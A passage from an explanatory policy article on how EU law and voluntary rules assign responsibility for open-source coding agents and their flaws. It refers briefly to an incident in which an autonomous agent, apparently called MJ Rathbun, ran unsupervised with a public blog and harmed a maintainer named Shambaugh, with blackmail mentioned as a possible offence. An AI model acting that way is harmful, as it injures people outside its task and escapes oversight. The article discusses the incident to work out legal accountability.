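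*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rule on marking synthetic audio, images, video and text.

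The same regulation bans AI systems for making sexual images of children, or of people without their consent. The ban is not aimed at coding agents, but the regulation's preamble addresses a problem that all open releases share, which is that people can get around a system's safeguards. When they do, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, and what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

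None of this would have helped Shambaugh much. The Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, frees people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and an unpaid social experiment might qualify. The operator might instead count as a provider, because the Act also covers people who build a system for their own use, but the authorities would still need to know who the operator was and whether the Act applied. The EU's AI Office can inspect premises, demand explanations and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on the companies it supervises directly, but it can't do any of that to someone it can't identify.

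### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software, fits coding agents better. It covers products that someone supplies commercially, even under an open-source licence. Signs of commercial supply include charging for the software, selling support for more than it costs to provide, using the software as a platform for selling other services, and accepting donations beyond the project's costs in order to make a profit.

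An open project doesn't become commercial just because it has regular releases or because companies contribute code or money. The Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for, so a volunteer who fixes one bug in Goose has no duties under it, however many people use the result.

Applying the test to particular agents takes some guesswork. The mini-SWE-agent, which comes from a university and isn't sold, is probably outside the Act. OpenAI gives Codex CLI away but uses it to sell access to models, which looks much more like commercial supply. OpenHands' paid enterprise version is commercial, and the free core may be too if it helps sell that version.

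The European Commission adopted guidance on these questions on 27 July 2026, though Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) stresses that it is not binding. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, the Commission generally treats freely available software as outside the Cyber Resilience Act unless it is part of a commercial activity.

A manufacturer that supplies an agent commercially will have to assess its security risks, document them and keep the assessment up to date. It must handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and give users a contact point that isn't purely automated. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027.

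Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due a month after the second notice. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

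These deadlines might not have applied to the OpenCode sign-in flaw that Anomaly quietly fixed on 28 September. The 24-hour rule covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and no such attack is known. The October break-in at OpenCode Console looks more like a reportable incident, if the service counts as part of a product supplied commercially in the EU.

The Act has lighter rules for stewards, organisations that support open-source software without selling it. SpringLex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* defines a steward as a legal person, such as a foundation or company, that provides sustained support for particular open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. An individual maintainer can't be a steward. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities on request (SpringLex, 2024). They may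 not put the CE mark, the EU's label for products that meet its rules, on the software.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the guidance for not exempting organisations that give only incidental support. A company that lends a project one engineer for a few months may therefore be unsure whether the Act's obligations apply to it.

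**Hosts and companies that reuse code.** Hosting open-source software on a public repository or package registry does not by itself count as supplying it, so the Act generally doesn't require GitHub to vet the agents it hosts. A company that builds an unpaid project's code into its own commercial product must check that the code doesn't make the product insecure. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it writes. These duties fall on a company that earns money from the code, though the maintainers still have to read its reports.

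The Act also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software. A project's developers could pay for the assessment, and so could the users, public bodies and companies that rely on it. For an agent with no income, this outside funding may be the most realistic way to pay for a review.

### Voluntary rules and foundations

The American guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary. A large customer can write it into a contract with an agent's vendor, but an unpaid project has no such contract, and the guidance gives an outsider like Shambaugh no claim against anyone.

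Foundations offer another kind of voluntary governance. The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and its first projects included Block's Goose and Anthropic's MCP standard. Unlike Gemini CLI, a project that moves to a foundation no longer depends on one company's product plans. A foundation can also require its projects to publish security contacts, announce fixes and sign releases. Under the European definition, the Linux Foundation would probably be a steward for software that it supports in this way.

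But a foundation has no more access to private installations than the original maintainers had. It can set conditions for using a project's name, but an open licence lets anyone ignore them by renaming a copy. Competing companies also fund and help run such foundations, and they may resist rules that would reveal how slowly they fix problems.

### Where to put the duties

Each of the four main candidates for legal duties could prevent some harm that the others can't.

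Publishers control the default settings, so a duty on them could improve thousands of installations at once. But many publishers are unpaid, and none can recall a copy. If individuals faced penalties for a stranger's use of their free code, it would be sensible for them to stop publishing or publish anonymously, and neither would make existing copies safer. Europe avoids most of this problem by concentrating on publishers that make money, but as a result, nobody may be legally required to repair a very popular agent with no commercial backer.

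There are far fewer hosts than publishers, and hosts can act quickly. A registry could scan uploads, verify publishers' accounts and remove an extension after a credible report. Requiring it to approve every version in advance would be harder to justify, because reviewers would struggle to tell a tool for testing security from one for breaking in, and waiting for approval would delay urgent fixes. Quick automated checks before publication and a deadline for answering complaints would be more practical.

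Closed-model providers can refuse harmful requests as they arrive. But catching an agent like MJ Rathbun might require them to compare records with one another, which would mean sharing customers' private code and conversations. Strict monitoring could also push careless or malicious users to run open-weight models on their own computers.

Deployers decide what an agent can reach and whether anyone watches it, so the case for holding them responsible for its actions is the strongest. They usually argue that they couldn't have predicted what the agent would do. That defence has some force for a single strange action, but it is much weaker for someone who gives an agent a public blog, tells it not to ask before replying and leaves it running after a complaint. Offences such as blackmail generally require intent, whereas a duty of reasonable supervision would cover this conduct without proof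 that the deployer wanted the harm.

Such a duty is useless if nobody can find the deployer. Shambaugh calls for rules that identify AI agents, make their operators liable and require platforms to enforce both. A public register of names would endanger people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A narrower rule could require every automated account to have a working contact for a responsible person on file with its host. The host would keep the contact private and use it when someone complained. Criminals would lie or use stolen accounts. But if the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely is correct, the matplotlib attack came from neglect, and a negligent operator has much less reason to give a false contact.
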